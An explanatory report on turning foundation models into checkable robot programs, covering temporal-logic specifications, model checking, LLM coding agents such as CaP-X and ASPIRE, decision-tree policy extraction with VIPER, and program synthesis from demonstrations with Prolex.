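# Distilling foundation models into verifiable robot programs

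## Robot programs, learned policies and the assurance gap

Distilling a foundation model into a robot program means using the model to produce a short piece of code, which a robot then runs. A foundation model has learned from broad data, and people can apply it to many tasks. In robotics it is usually a language model, or a vision-language model that accepts images as well as text. These models contain enough information about household objects to direct a robot through a chore, but their behaviour is hard to inspect. Nobody can search a few billion numerical weights for the ones that determine whether the robot stops for a person. An engineer can, however, read a program, run it in a simulator and check it against written rules before the robot moves. These checks are less useful when the code leaves out more of what the robot does, and it can leave out most of it.

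### Behaviour in weights and behaviour in code

A policy maps a robot's observations to its actions. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the policy is a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs robot actions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral thesis on robots whose behaviour people can check, gives the example of RT-2, a vision-language model extended to output robot actions. Such a policy can act on the meaning of a request without expressing that meaning in a form that someone could check.

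Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list common criticisms of learned policies: they are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to situations unlike their training, and are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Proofs about neural policies exist, and one of the survey's two main parts covers them, but every method relies on its own assumptions about the environment and the policy. The complexity that makes the newest policies useful also makes them hard to analyse.

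*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that write code for physical tasks, compares three ways to carry out the instruction "put the moka pot on the stove". A VLA turns images and the instruction directly into arm movements. A planner picks skills one at a time from a fixed menu, first to pick up the pot and then to set it down on the stove. A program finds the pot in the camera image, chooses a grasp on the handle, lifts, moves above the burner, lowers and lets go. Afterwards, the VLA still has its weights, the planner has a transcript of its choices, and the program has explicit logic that a person can read and change. Moving the pot to the left burner instead may only require changing one target in the code, if the robot's functions can identify that burner.

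A robot program is executable code that calls a robot's perception and action functions, or an equivalent form such as a behaviour tree, a tree-shaped controller whose nodes succeed, fail or keep running. Li and colleagues find that whether programs or vision-language-action models (VLAs) complete more tasks depends on the task. Success rates do not measure how much of a system's behaviour can be checked.

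### A program that fetches an apple

Suppose a home robot is told to go to the kitchen and, if there is an apple, bring it to the table. *Robo-Instruct* (Hu, Guha and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar task, "Pick up an apple if you see one here."

```python
def fetch_apple():
    go_to("kitchen")
    if is_in_room("apple"):
        pick("apple")
        go_to("table")
        place("apple")
```

The four functions are primitives, which the program can call but does not implement. The main advantage of the remaining code is that it is short. It has two paths, one for when the robot finds an apple and one for when it doesn't. A reader can see that the robot stays in the kitchen when it finds no apple, and can add a line that sends it back to report that there was none. An engineer can test that branch without a real kitchen by replacing `is_in_room` with a stand-in that always returns false.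 The same test on a VLA would require a collection of images of kitchens without apples, and good behaviour on those images would not establish how the network behaves on a new one. Because the program has so few paths, an algorithm can go through all of them, which makes it practical to prove properties of the code.

The drawback is that the program doesn't show how the functions it calls work. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (2023) introduces CodeBotler, a system that runs code of this kind on real robots. When CodeBotler reaches a call such as `go_to("lobby")`, it publishes "lobby" as a goal, and a separate server on the robot picks the goal up. That server controls the route, the speed and the reaction to a child in the corridor. Similarly, `is_in_room` relies on a camera, an object detector and some threshold for calling a reddish blob an apple, but it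 returns only true or false to the program. `pick` covers the choice of grasp and the closing of the gripper.

A primitive can also be a learned policy instead of conventional software. Li and colleagues observe that robot builders increasingly expose such policies as functions for programs to call. In HyMeS, one of the systems they review, a readable program keeps track of what has happened so far and steers a VLA, but the VLA's neural network still produces the robot's movements.

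Primitives also depend on conditions that nobody wrote down. A placing skill that works from a tidy starting position may fail after a grasp has left the object tilted. Li and colleagues cite a study of VLA skills that an agent chained together on BEHAVIOR-1K, a household benchmark. One picking skill succeeded 96.5% of the time in isolation, yet across ten chained tasks the robot got on average only 19.5% of the way through the reference plan. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because people scored progress by hand from videos instead of using the benchmark's own success measure. One major reported cause of failure was that each skill began in states unlike the curated ones its developers had used. Reading `pick` followed by `go_to` line by line would not reveal this problem.

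### Three things called distillation

In machine learning, distillation means transferring the behaviour of a large model into something smaller or simpler. For robot programs, the term refers to at least three procedures, and what an engineer has to check depends on which one was used.

The simplest method is for the foundation model to write the program itself. Li and colleagues credit Code as Policies with making this idea concrete. It gives a language model a few examples, and the model writes Python that queries perception functions, does some geometry and calls control primitives. The model's role can end once it has written the code. Because the code is not meant to reproduce what the model would have done at each moment, it has to be judged by whether it completes the task and follows the rules.

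A program can also be fitted to recorded behaviour. Demo2Code, another system in the same survey, condenses a few demonstrations into a description of the task and then expands the description into code. An engineer can also start from a trained policy, by querying a neural controller in many situations and fitting a decision tree to its outputs. The engineer can then measure how often the tree agrees with the controller. This shows whether the fit succeeded, but not whether the program is safe, because if the controller bumps into people, a tree that closely matches it probably will too.

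*Robo-Instruct* transfers the ability to write programs to small models. Hu and colleagues use a Llama-3 model to invent tasks and write a program for each, reject the programs that fail in simulated worlds, and train the small models on the rest. They do this because the large proprietary models that write robot programs well cannot run on the robot, need a network connection, respond slowly and raise privacy concerns. But the result is still a neural network, and although training on checked programs can make good programs more likely, it does not guarantee that the next one will be correct. Each new program therefore needs its own check.

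### Three rules for the apple program

Checking a robot's behavior requires a specification, which is a precise statement, usually in logic, of what the robot must always or never do. Specifications use propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment, such as `person_observed`. A run of the robot can then be represented as a sequence of steps, each with the set of propositions that are true at that step.

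Temporal logic adds operators that refer to the order of those steps. With p and q as propositions, the four common ones are:

- X p: p is true at the next step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G p: p is true now and at every later step ("always").
- p U q: q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that ("until").

None of these operators measures time in seconds. "Next" means the next step of the model the engineer has chosen, and a step might last a hundredth of a second or as long as a trip to the kitchen.

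Three rules for the home robot will serve as specifications.

- The person rule, `G(person_observed → X stop)`: whenever the robot observes a person, it stops at the next step.
- The presence rule: the robot never picks an object that it has not found in the room. For the apple this is `G(pick → apple_found)`, where `apple_found` is true once `is_in_room("apple")` has returned true.
- The single pick-up rule: the robot picks at most once in a run, or `G(pick → X G ¬pick)`, where ¬ means "not" and each call to `pick` counts as one step.

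All three resemble rules that researchers have used. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) gives an outdoor robot the rule `G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity)`. This forbids a driving command in the step after the robot detects a pedestrian, whereas the person rule requires a stop. Hu and colleagues reject programs that try to pick up an apple that isn't there or hold two objects at once. The single pick-up rule is stricter than their limit on holding objects, since it also forbids putting one apple down and going back for another.

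The choice of operator affects what a rule requires. Written as `¬pick U apple_found`, the presence rule forbids picking until the robot has found an apple, but "until" also requires that it eventually find one. A robot that searched a kitchen with no apple and correctly picked nothing up would break the rule.

These three rules are all safety specifications, which Yang and colleagues define through bad prefixes. Any run that breaks such a rule has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can repair it. "The apple eventually reaches the table" is a different kind of requirement, because at any finite point the robot could still put the apple there. Safety rules alone are easy to satisfy, since a robot that stays motionless in its dock all day meets all three.

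The apple program does well on two of them. It contains one `pick`, outside any loop, so it cannot call the function twice in a run. The call is inside the `if`, so it happens only after `is_in_room` has returned true. The program does not implement the person rule, because it never calls `stop` or any function that could detect a person. If someone walks into the corridor while the robot is on its way to the kitchen, nothing in the program reacts. `go_to` may have been built to stop the robot in that case, but nobody can establish that from the program.

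### No failure seen, and no failure possible

Testing means running the program, in the real world or in a simulator, and recording whether it fails. Formal verification means proving that every behaviour of a mathematical model of the program meets the specification. Model checking is a form of verification in which an algorithm explores all the states of a finite model. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that violates the specification. Both testing and model checking can expose a fault, but when neither finds one, only model checking has shown that every behaviour of the model meets the specification.

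A program that passes all its tests may still fail in other situations. Manganaris and colleagues note that falsification, the deliberate search for inputs that break a rule, is good at finding bugs but guarantees nothing when it finds none. Suppose a program fails in 1% of the situations it might meet, and an engineer tests it in 100 situations drawn independently at random (Hu and colleagues also run each candidate program 100 times). The chance that it passes all 100 tests is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A program that fails 3% of the time would pass them all about one time in twenty. Rules that say "always" are also difficult to test because, as Quartey notes, a robot that has behaved safely so far has not shown that it will do so for ever.

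In the apple example, situations missing from the simulator are a bigger worry than random sampling. If half the simulated kitchens contain an apple, 100 runs will almost certainly exercise both branches. But if the simulator has no people in it, the program will pass the person rule however many runs there are, because the tests never create the situation the rule covers.

A successful proof supports a stronger statement, that no failure is possible in this model. If the model lets a person appear at any step, the checker finds a counterexample almost at once: `person_observed` becomes true as the robot sets off, and the robot's next step is to look round for apples instead of stopping. Yang and colleagues argue for proofs because tests can miss corner cases that an exhaustive search will reach. However, the proof applies only to situations the model includes. If an engineer models a house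 where nobody is ever home, the checker will prove that the apple program obeys the person rule. That proof will be valid, but it will provide no more assurance than the million runs in the simulator without people.

People also ask a language model to review the code, which takes less work than either method but is not verification in this sense. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and check the behaviour of agents built on language models, warns that a model that generates an unsafe plan can also justify that plan when it reviews its own work.

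Reviews like that can still be useful as one opinion among several, which weak supervision can combine. It replaces expensive, careful human labels with cheaper, imperfect labels from several sources, and uses them to train a model or choose among candidates. Each source, called a labelling function, is a rule, program or model that votes on an example or abstains. For the apple program, one might be a simulator run, another a vision-language model applied to a photograph of the table taken afterwards, and a third a script that rejects any code with `pick` outside an `if`. A statistical procedure uses the votes to estimate how reliable each source is, then combines them into a probability that the program is good. This is a weaker claim than a proof, and the procedure does not catch errors that all the sources share.

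### The assurance gap

Quartey writes of a "capability–assurance gap". Capability is what a robot can accomplish, and assurance is the evidence and reasoning that support confidence in its behaviour under stated conditions. A robot can be capable without this assurance, since a high success rate does not establish that it kept every constraint on a particular occasion. The assurance gap, in a slightly narrower sense, is the difference between what someone has shown about a robot's behaviour and what they would have to show to rely on it.

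A proof about a program narrows the assurance gap but does not close it. In Quartey's account, a verified plan is correct relative to a specification, a grounding and an action model, and the apple program depends on all three. The specification may not express what the user wanted, as when a user says "bring the apples" and the program follows the single pick-up rule. The grounding links propositions to the physical world. If the detector mistakes a tomato for an apple, `apple_found` is true and the presence rule holds, but the robot brings a tomato to the table. The action model assumes that each primitive does what its name suggests. If the apple slips and `pick` retries without reporting it, the robot makes several attempts while the program records one.

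The gap differs in size between rules, even though the code is the same. It is small for the single pick-up rule, since almost everything that matters is visible in the program and the one open question is whether `pick` retries. The presence rule depends on a detector, whose error rate someone has to measure, and on the apple staying in place between the check and the grasp.

The person rule is the hardest to fix. An obvious repair is to add a loop before each `go_to` that keeps the robot stopped until a new function, `person_observed()`, returns false. The repaired program can pass a proof if the model treats the whole drive as one step and lets the value of `person_observed` change only when the program calls the function. On a real robot, the drive to the kitchen might take half a minute. If a person steps into the corridor five seconds after the check, the program will not look for people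 again until `go_to` returns, and stopping the robot once again depends on the server behind that call.

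## How a foundation model writes a robot program

A language model writes code like the apple program when given an instruction, a list of primitives and some worked examples. An interpreter then runs the code, and each call either reads a sensor or moves the robot. The biggest change since 2022 is that, after the first run, coding agents look at what went wrong and rewrite the program, often many times, before anyone measures its success.

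### From instruction to running code

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic procedure. The prompt contains hints and examples. The hints are mostly import lines that name the available functions, such as one that returns an object's position. Each example pairs an instruction, written as a Python comment, with code that carries it out. The new instruction goes at the end as one more comment, and the model (OpenAI's Codex in most of the experiments) continues the text with code.

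Here is a program in the style of one of theirs, for the instruction "while the apple is to the left of the bowl, move it right 5 cm at a time":

```python
while get_pos("apple")[0] < get_pos("bowl")[0]:
    target = get_pos("apple") + [0.05, 0]
    put_first_on_second("apple", target)
```

`get_pos` is a perception call that runs an object detector and returns coordinates. The second line adds five centimetres to one coordinate, and the third passes the result to a control primitive that picks up the apple and puts it down there. Because the loop reads the apple's position again on every pass, it can correct for the apple rolling back a little. A planner with a fixed set of skills would need a specific skill for moving things a bit to the right.

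The loop also makes this program harder to check than the one that fetches an apple. Nothing limits the number of passes, so the robot may never stop if the detector keeps reporting a tomato to the left of the bowl as the apple. The program breaks the single pick-up rule if the loop runs more than once.

Liang and colleagues' system rejects any program that contains an import statement, a name beginning with two underscores, or a call to `exec` or `eval`, the Python functions that run text as code. It then runs the remaining programs with Python's own `exec`, supplying a dictionary of the functions they may call. This filter protects the computer but not the people near the robot. For example, it accepts a program that drives the robot down a corridor at full speed, because that program contains none of the forbidden items.

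The model may also call functions that don't exist yet. The system finds them by parsing the code, asks the model to write each one, and repeats this for the new functions. On 37 robotics coding problems, the largest Codex model passed 95% of the time with this method and 81% without it. The tests were unit tests with no robot involved. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes every instruction is feasible, and that they cannot tell in advance whether a response will be correct.

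### How much the primitives do

Early systems gave the model convenient functions such as a scripted pick-and-place, so it was unclear how much of their success came from the model. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, measured this by having 12 models write programs for seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. They varied what the programs could call:

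- High-level functions, with exact object positions taken from the simulator. A real robot has no access to this privileged information.
- The same functions, with perception models working from camera images.
- Low-level functions only, such as one that segments an image and one that solves for joint angles, with examples of how to use them.
- The same low-level functions without the examples.

Average success fell at each step down this list. In the last setting, no model matched the 88.5% average success rate of programs that seven of the paper's authors wrote with the same functions. The comparison favours the humans, who could run and debug their code, while each model had a single attempt. Code that failed to run explains only part of the drop in success, so some programs ran without an error and still failed the task.

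The level of the primitives also affects what a check can cover. A call to a high-level `pick` hides the choice of grasp, whereas a program built from low-level functions has to specify it. One program in *CaP-X* considers only grasps that approach from above, but falls back on the highest-scoring grasp if there are none. An engineer can read that rule and object to the fallback. But programs like this are long and full of coordinates and thresholds, which makes it much harder to prove properties of them than of a short list of calls.

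Models did better when they could try again, and seeing error messages and printed output after each attempt helped most of them. Adding raw camera images made results worse than text alone. Fu and colleagues suggest this may be because models have had little training that combines code with pictures of physical tasks. Having a vision-language model describe what had changed in the scene worked better. The researchers' agent, CaP-Agent0, combines these descriptions with nine helper functions extracted from earlier successful programs, and merges several candidate programs into one at each turn. Using only low-level functions, it matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks.

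### ASPIRE: debugging, storing repairs and searching

CaP-Agent0 writes new code for every trial and carries nothing it learns from one task to the next. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that practises on a task, keeps the finished program and saves its repairs for use in other tasks.

Its execution engine records the inputs, outputs and any error of every primitive call, along with images from immediately before and after. In one case, a simulated household robot had to fetch a radio from a table but never reached it. The record showed that perception had returned a position and that every call to `navigate_to_pose` had then failed. The target was within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside the margin that the motion planner keeps clear to avoid collisions. The agent left perception and grasping unchanged and rewrote the approach to try several directions around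 the radio, which worked.

The skill library stores repairs like this as short notes for later agents. Each note gives the symptom, the conditions in which the fix applies, the fix and sometimes a sketch of the code. A separate agent must reproduce the success before a note is added to the library.

Repeated repair can also get stuck on a bad plan. For these cases, ASPIRE uses evolutionary search. In each round, the agent writes several new programs, drawing on the three best so far and the failures of earlier ones, and runs them all. The search stops when a program reaches a success threshold or the budget runs out.

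Lu and colleagues use different random seeds for debugging and testing. A seed fixes where the objects are, which distractors are present and how the robot starts. On LIBERO-Pro, a set of short manipulation tasks with altered layouts or instructions, the agent debugs on 15 seeds per task and the final program runs on 50 others. Lu and colleagues also use harder one-arm and two-arm tasks from Robosuite and two household chores from BEHAVIOR-1K.

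| Benchmark | Practice / test seeds | CaP-Agent0 | ASPIRE, Claude Opus 4.6 | ASPIRE, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Pro, 60 short tasks | 15 / 50 | 18% | 72% | 99% |
| Robosuite, 7 tasks | 25 / 100 | 68% | 81% | 100% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, soda can | 10 / 25 | 72% | 88% | 100% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, radio | 10 / 25 | 56% | 88% | 100% |

On the first two benchmarks, one fixed program per task must handle all the test seeds, so someone could check that program before it runs. On BEHAVIOR-1K, the agent writes the code one block at a time while the robot is working. No complete program exists beforehand, so an engineer could check the system behind the high scores in the last two rows only while it runs.

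A newer model probably accounts for some of ASPIRE's lead over CaP-Agent0. The CaP-Agent0 figures for LIBERO-Pro and BEHAVIOR-1K are identical to those in *CaP-X*, where the agent used Gemini-3-Pro and other models from late 2025. The ablation is better evidence of the method's effect because it keeps the model the same. When Opus 4.6 wrote each LIBERO-Pro program in one attempt, given 15 example programs, it succeeded 14% of the time. Debugging raised this to 62%, and evolutionary search to 72%. Lu and colleagues credit the first increase to the execution engine, but according to their detailed tables, those programs were repaired using both the engine and the skill library, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

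A different experiment does isolate the library's effect. On 20 longer tasks, with no debugging allowed, success rose from about 5% with an empty library to about 31% with notes from 90 other tasks. The gains were uneven, and more notes can evidently mislead the agent as well as help it. On one task, putting two items in a basket, success was 78% with an empty library, 2% with notes from 50 tasks and 70% with notes from all 90.

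Search was expensive for what it added. In a repeat of the Opus 4.6 runs on the 60 LIBERO-Pro tasks, debugging cost an estimated $1,376 and search another $2,761. With Opus 5.5, debugging alone reached about 99% success, so search could add almost nothing. The choice of model mattered more. On ten of these tasks, with debugging from an empty library and no search, success ranged from 15% with GPT-6 Luna to 99% with Opus 5.5.

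A small test of repeatability may be the most useful result for anyone who has to approve a particular program, because a system's average success rate is a poor guide to whether one program works. Lu and colleagues ran the debugging three times from scratch with Opus 4.6. The averages over ten tasks were close, between 59% and 67%, but for opening a middle drawer, the three runs produced programs that worked 0%, 100% and 0% of the time.

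There is less evidence from physical robots. Notes from simulation helped an agent write programs for a two-armed robot with different hardware and functions. The robot lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 trials with the notes and 13 without them. It opened and pushed a drawer in 11 of 20 trials with the notes, but the agent never produced a working program for this task without them. On the same type of robot, GPT-6 Astra failed to solve a Rubik's Cube in its first session, which lasted 51 minutes, and solved it in the next two, in 39 and 77 minutes. A person gave it initial guidance and reset the scene between sessions.

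### Programs against neural policies

In the first comparison of this kind, Liang and colleagues tested their programs in simulation against CLIPort, a neural policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On familiar instructions about spatial arrangement, CLIPort scored 97% and the programs 89%. On unfamiliar instructions with unfamiliar objects or places, CLIPort scored almost zero and the programs 62%.

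LIBERO-Pro repeats the test with newer policies. It alters tasks from LIBERO, an older benchmark, by swapping the positions of objects or changing the instruction to name a different object. OpenVLA and π0, two well-known VLAs, scored zero on all three suites of short tasks. A stronger VLA, π0.5, averaged 25% when positions changed and 1% when instructions did. CaP-Agent0, which used camera images and low-level functions without the simulator's exact positions, averaged 20% and 16%, respectively. ASPIRE with Opus 4.6 reached 77% and 67%.

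ASPIRE had an advantage over the VLAs, however, because its agent practised on the altered tasks, with the simulator scoring every attempt, while the VLAs had trained on different instructions. The comparison without debugging on the 20 longer tasks is fairer, because ASPIRE had practised only on other tasks. ASPIRE scored 23% on changed positions and 38% on changed instructions, while π0.5 scored 8% and 1%. None of these figures compares programs with a VLA on the layouts and instructions it trained on, which is where CLIPort did best.

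The programs also rely heavily on their primitives, which include a motion planner that engineers built and neural networks that segment images and propose grasps.

Programs are usually weakest at tasks that depend on continuous contact. Fu and colleagues call them brittle for insertion and pouring, where the robot has to keep adjusting to what it sees and feels, and suggest that programs call a VLA for such movements. That judgement may quickly become outdated. ASPIRE succeeded at Robosuite's nut-assembly task 9% of the time with Opus 4.6 and 100% of the time with Opus 5.5, although Lu and colleagues did not test a VLA on that task. Li and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that programs do better when the structure of a task changes, and in several long or constrained tasks. This fits the LIBERO-Pro results, but it is not a reason to prefer a program for tasks like folding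 a shirt.

### The usual errors

*CaP-X* and *ASPIRE* both describe enough failures to show what tends to go wrong and which checks would detect it, though neither counts errors by type.

Arguments of the wrong type are the easiest errors to catch. If a program passes an object's name to a function that expects coordinates, the interpreter will usually stop with an error. In early trials of *CaP-X*, programs from open-source models failed to run so often that Fu and colleagues added usage examples to the documentation, which helped almost every model. An argument of the right type but the wrong value is harder to catch because the program can still run. For example, `go_to("bedroom")` runs without an error even when the apple the robot needs is in the kitchen. Catching this kind of mistake requires testing what the program does, as in RoboEval, a benchmark that runs generated programs in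 a simulator.

Other programs skip a step that later steps depend on. A small Qwen model, asked to stack a red cube on a green one, wrote code that located both cubes, moved the gripper above the green cube and opened the gripper without having picked up the red cube. After reinforcement learning in simulation, the model included the grasp, and its success on a real robot rose from 3 of 25 trials to 19 of 25. A model checker can find this kind of mistake from the order of the calls if someone has specified that the robot must be holding an object before placing it.

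Geometry is harder to check. The same Qwen program placed the cube 5 cm above the other one's position, whatever the size of the cubes. CaP-Agent0 once reached too high for an apple and succeeded only after a person typed "grasped the apple too high". *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and text, identifies physical grounding as the central bottleneck because code is discrete, while the movement it controls is continuous and uncertain. Geometric errors can also make a program's own tests unreliable. One CaP-Agent0 program treated a cube as lifted if its estimated height was above 15 cm, assuming the table was at about zero. On a high enough table, it would report success with the cube still lying there. A proof about the sequence of calls would not reveal this error, but simulator runs with tables of different heights might.

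A program can pass every check even if the model misread the instruction. One task in *ASPIRE* is to push a plate to the front of the stove, with a bowl and a box in the way. Opus 5.5's program shoved both obstacles aside and then pushed the plate. GPT-6 Astra's program lifted the plate over them and set it down, which is not pushing, yet Lu and colleagues show it as a success. The simulator's test evidently checks the plate's final position. Whether either behaviour is acceptable depends on what the user meant, and perhaps on what is in the box. If the same model also writes the specification, it may repeat the misreading there.

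### What the target language makes checkable

The language the model writes in determines how many of these errors a checker can rule out in advance. Unrestricted Python is the most expressive and the hardest to analyse. A program can loop without limit, define new functions and use any available library, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it stops. A checker has to simplify the code first, so its proof covers only the simplified version.

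A restricted command language avoids much of this by leaving out the difficult features. If a program can contain only a fixed set of commands, conditions and loops with a maximum count, an algorithm can list every path through it. VeBot, a system for verifying generated robot programs, uses a restricted language. The restriction makes some useful programs impossible to write, including the loop that nudges the apple until it passes the bowl.

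Behaviour trees restrict the structure of the program instead. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of code in AI agents, describes Code-BT, which compiles generated programs into behaviour trees. This form suits the person rule because a controller typically re-evaluates the tree many times a second, so a condition near the top that checks for people can interrupt a drive to the kitchen already under way. The Python version has to wait for `go_to` to return. The benefit depends on `go_to` stopping promptly when the tree interrupts it, which is again a property of the primitive.

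With a planning file, the model does not write the steps at all. Li and colleagues count such files as programs, along with temporal-logic formulas, because a planner or controller turns them into behaviour. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format, the apple task might include this action:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?o)
  :precondition (and (found ?o) (not (has-picked)))
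  :effect (and (holding ?o) (has-picked)))
```

A planner may use `pick` only when its preconditions are true. Every plan it produces therefore obeys the presence rule and the single pick-up rule, as long as other actions set `found` correctly and none resets `has-picked`. A reviewer has a reasonable chance of spotting a forgotten precondition, because it is now a missing line in a short file. But because of the effect line, the planner treats the object as held after every pick, even if the apple slips.

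In some systems, the model writes no program and instead issues one structured call at a time, choosing the next after seeing the result, as GPT-6 Astra did with the Rubik's Cube. Li and colleagues exclude these calls from their definition of a program because nothing specifies the robot's behaviour ahead of time. A monitor can still block a bad call just before it runs, but it can't establish what the robot will do five calls later.

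The agents in *CaP-X* and *ASPIRE* all wrote Python on the simulated benchmarks, so the best success rates there come from programs in the language that is hardest to verify. Neither paper tests how much lower the success rates would be if the same models wrote behaviour trees or planning files instead.

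## Extracting programs from demonstrations and trained policies

An engineer can use an algorithm to fit a program to existing behaviour, such as a neural controller's decisions or a recording of a person doing a chore, instead of having a model write the code. The program may match that behaviour almost all the time and still have a serious fault.

### Fitting a decision tree to a neural controller

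*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an early method of this kind. The teacher is a neural network already trained on the task by reinforcement learning. The student is a decision tree, in which each internal node compares one number from the state with a threshold and each leaf gives an action.

The obvious approach is to record the teacher at work and fit a tree to its decisions. But the tree will make small mistakes, and a mistake can put the robot in a situation that the teacher never got into, so the recording contains no example of what to do there. An older algorithm, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the student act during data collection. VIPER follows the same loop:

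1. Run the current student and record the states it reaches. The first round uses the teacher instead.
2. Label each state with the action the teacher would take there.
3. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds and fit a new tree to them.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

DAGGER, in its basic form, counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, whereas VIPER weights states by how much a wrong action could cost. It gets the costs from the teacher's estimates of future reward. V(s) is the total reward the teacher collects from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if the robot takes action a once and the teacher makes every decision after that. If the student picks action π(s), its loss in that state is:

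ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s))

The loss is zero when the student picks the teacher's action. Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected sum of these losses along the student's own path equals the reward it gives up compared with the teacher. VIPER does not change the standard tree-fitting algorithm to minimise this loss. Instead, it gives each state a weight equal to the cost of the worst available action, and draws training examples in proportion to the weights:

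w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

Suppose a home robot's data contains 1,000 corridor states, and the robot can either drive or stop. In 990 of them the corridor is empty, and stopping wastes a little time, which carries a penalty of 1. In the other 10 a person is in the way, and driving carries a penalty of 100. A tree with a single leaf that always outputs "drive" agrees with the teacher in 99% of the states. Weighting each state by the penalty for the wrong action gives the empty states a total weight of 990 and the states with a person a total of 1,000, so about half of the resampled training examples contain a person. The one-leaf tree is wrong on about half of these examples, and adding a node that tests for people would greatly reduce its error.

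Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward a student can lose, but it applies only to students with a convex training loss, where training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. It doesn't cover decision trees, for which the method is a heuristic supported by experiments. On the Atari game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input instead of pixels, VIPER matched the teacher's perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAGGER needed 7,967.

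### What the proofs about the trees covered

A decision tree divides the possible states into boxes and assigns one action to each box. If the physics is also simple, a solver can check every state at once. Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle at the bottom of the screen. VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in testing. The researchers then wrote the tree and the game's rules as linear inequalities and used Z3, a solver for logical formulas, to search for a starting position from which the player would lose.

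Z3 found one: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Adding one node at the top of the tree fixed the problem, as did making the paddle slightly longer. After either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the player never loses. The proof covers games of any length because it shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps.

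The other results on extracted trees have narrower conditions. Cart-pole, a standard control exercise, consists of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

| Task | Size of tree | Property shown | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes before the repair | The player never loses | The ball starts in the upper half and keeps a minimum vertical speed; no friction |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up | First ten steps only; linear approximation of the physics |
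| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 nodes, with a linear formula at each leaf | The system settles at its target | Starts very close to the target; polynomial approximation of the physics |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Small changes to the state do not change the action | Five randomly chosen states |

For the balancing task, the researchers had to replace their first teacher, a neural network, because neither it nor the tree extracted from it was stable. Both got perfect scores, but the score only required the pole not to fall. The researchers then used a controller from classical control theory, which has its own stability guarantee, as the teacher and extracted a tree they could verify.

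They could not try to prove that the tree never loses at Atari Pong, because they had no equations for the game. They could still compute how far the state could shift before the tree's action changed, which took less than three seconds per state. A specialised verification tool, run on a neural network for the same game, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

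A tree that a solver can handle may still be too big for a person to read. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and earned slightly less reward than its teacher. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER's trees because nobody could work through a deep one by hand, even though someone can always list the rules behind an action. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are also larger than their performance requires.

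### From one demonstration to a program with loops

VIPER can query its teacher any number of times, but a person might demonstrate a chore only once. A decision tree is also a poor match for most chores, because it chooses each action from the current state and cannot express "do this in every room". *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks (Extended Version)* (Patton, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) presents Prolex, which produces programs with nested loops and conditions from a single demonstration.

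In the main example, a hotel worker shows a robot how to collect dirty sheets. The first room has one dirty sheet and one clean sheet on the bed, and the second has two dirty ones. The worker goes to each room, opens the laundry bin, puts the dirty sheets in one at a time and closes the bin.

Prolex first replaces each of the 12 actions with a symbol that keeps the type of object but drops its identity. The demonstration becomes the string ROGPCROGPGPC, where R stands for going to a room, O for opening a bin, G for grabbing a sheet, P for putting it in the bin and C for closing the bin. Prolex then looks for short regular expressions that match the string. In these patterns, a star means "repeat any number of times" and a question mark means "optional". One match is (RO(GP)\*C)\*. Stars become loops and question marks become `if` statements, so each pattern gives a sketch, which is a program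 with the control flow filled in and blanks for the object types and conditions. Prolex also adds the perception calls that the robot needs before it can act on an object, since the demonstration does not record them.

The finished program, written here in Python, is:

```python
for room in scan_locations("room"):
    go_to(room)
    bin = scan_objects("bin")[0]
    open_bin(bin)
    for bed in scan_objects("bed"):
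        for sheet in scan_objects("sheet"):
            if is_dirty(sheet) and is_on(sheet, bed):
                grab(sheet)
                put_in(sheet, bin)
    close_bin(bin)
```

Filling in the blanks is the slow part, because a house contains many types of objects with many properties. Prolex describes the unfinished program in English and uses BERT, a small language model that predicts missing words, to rank the options. For the outer of the two inner loops, BERT gave "bed" a probability of 0.8, "chair" 0.1 and "mug" 0.05. For the condition on the sheet, it gave "dirty" 0.75 and "folded" 0.2. Prolex tries the most likely options first, so a poor guess by BERT slows the search. It can't cause Prolex to accept a program that contradicts the demonstration, because Prolex runs every finished candidate and compares its actions with the recording.

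Prolex also discards sketches that can't work. The pattern (RO(GP)\*C)\* has no question mark, so its sketch has no `if`. A version that loops over all the sheets in each room would grab at least four, but the worker grabbed only three, so Prolex can reject that version by counting, without trying the remaining options. Patton and colleagues prove that this step never discards a sketch that has a correct completion.

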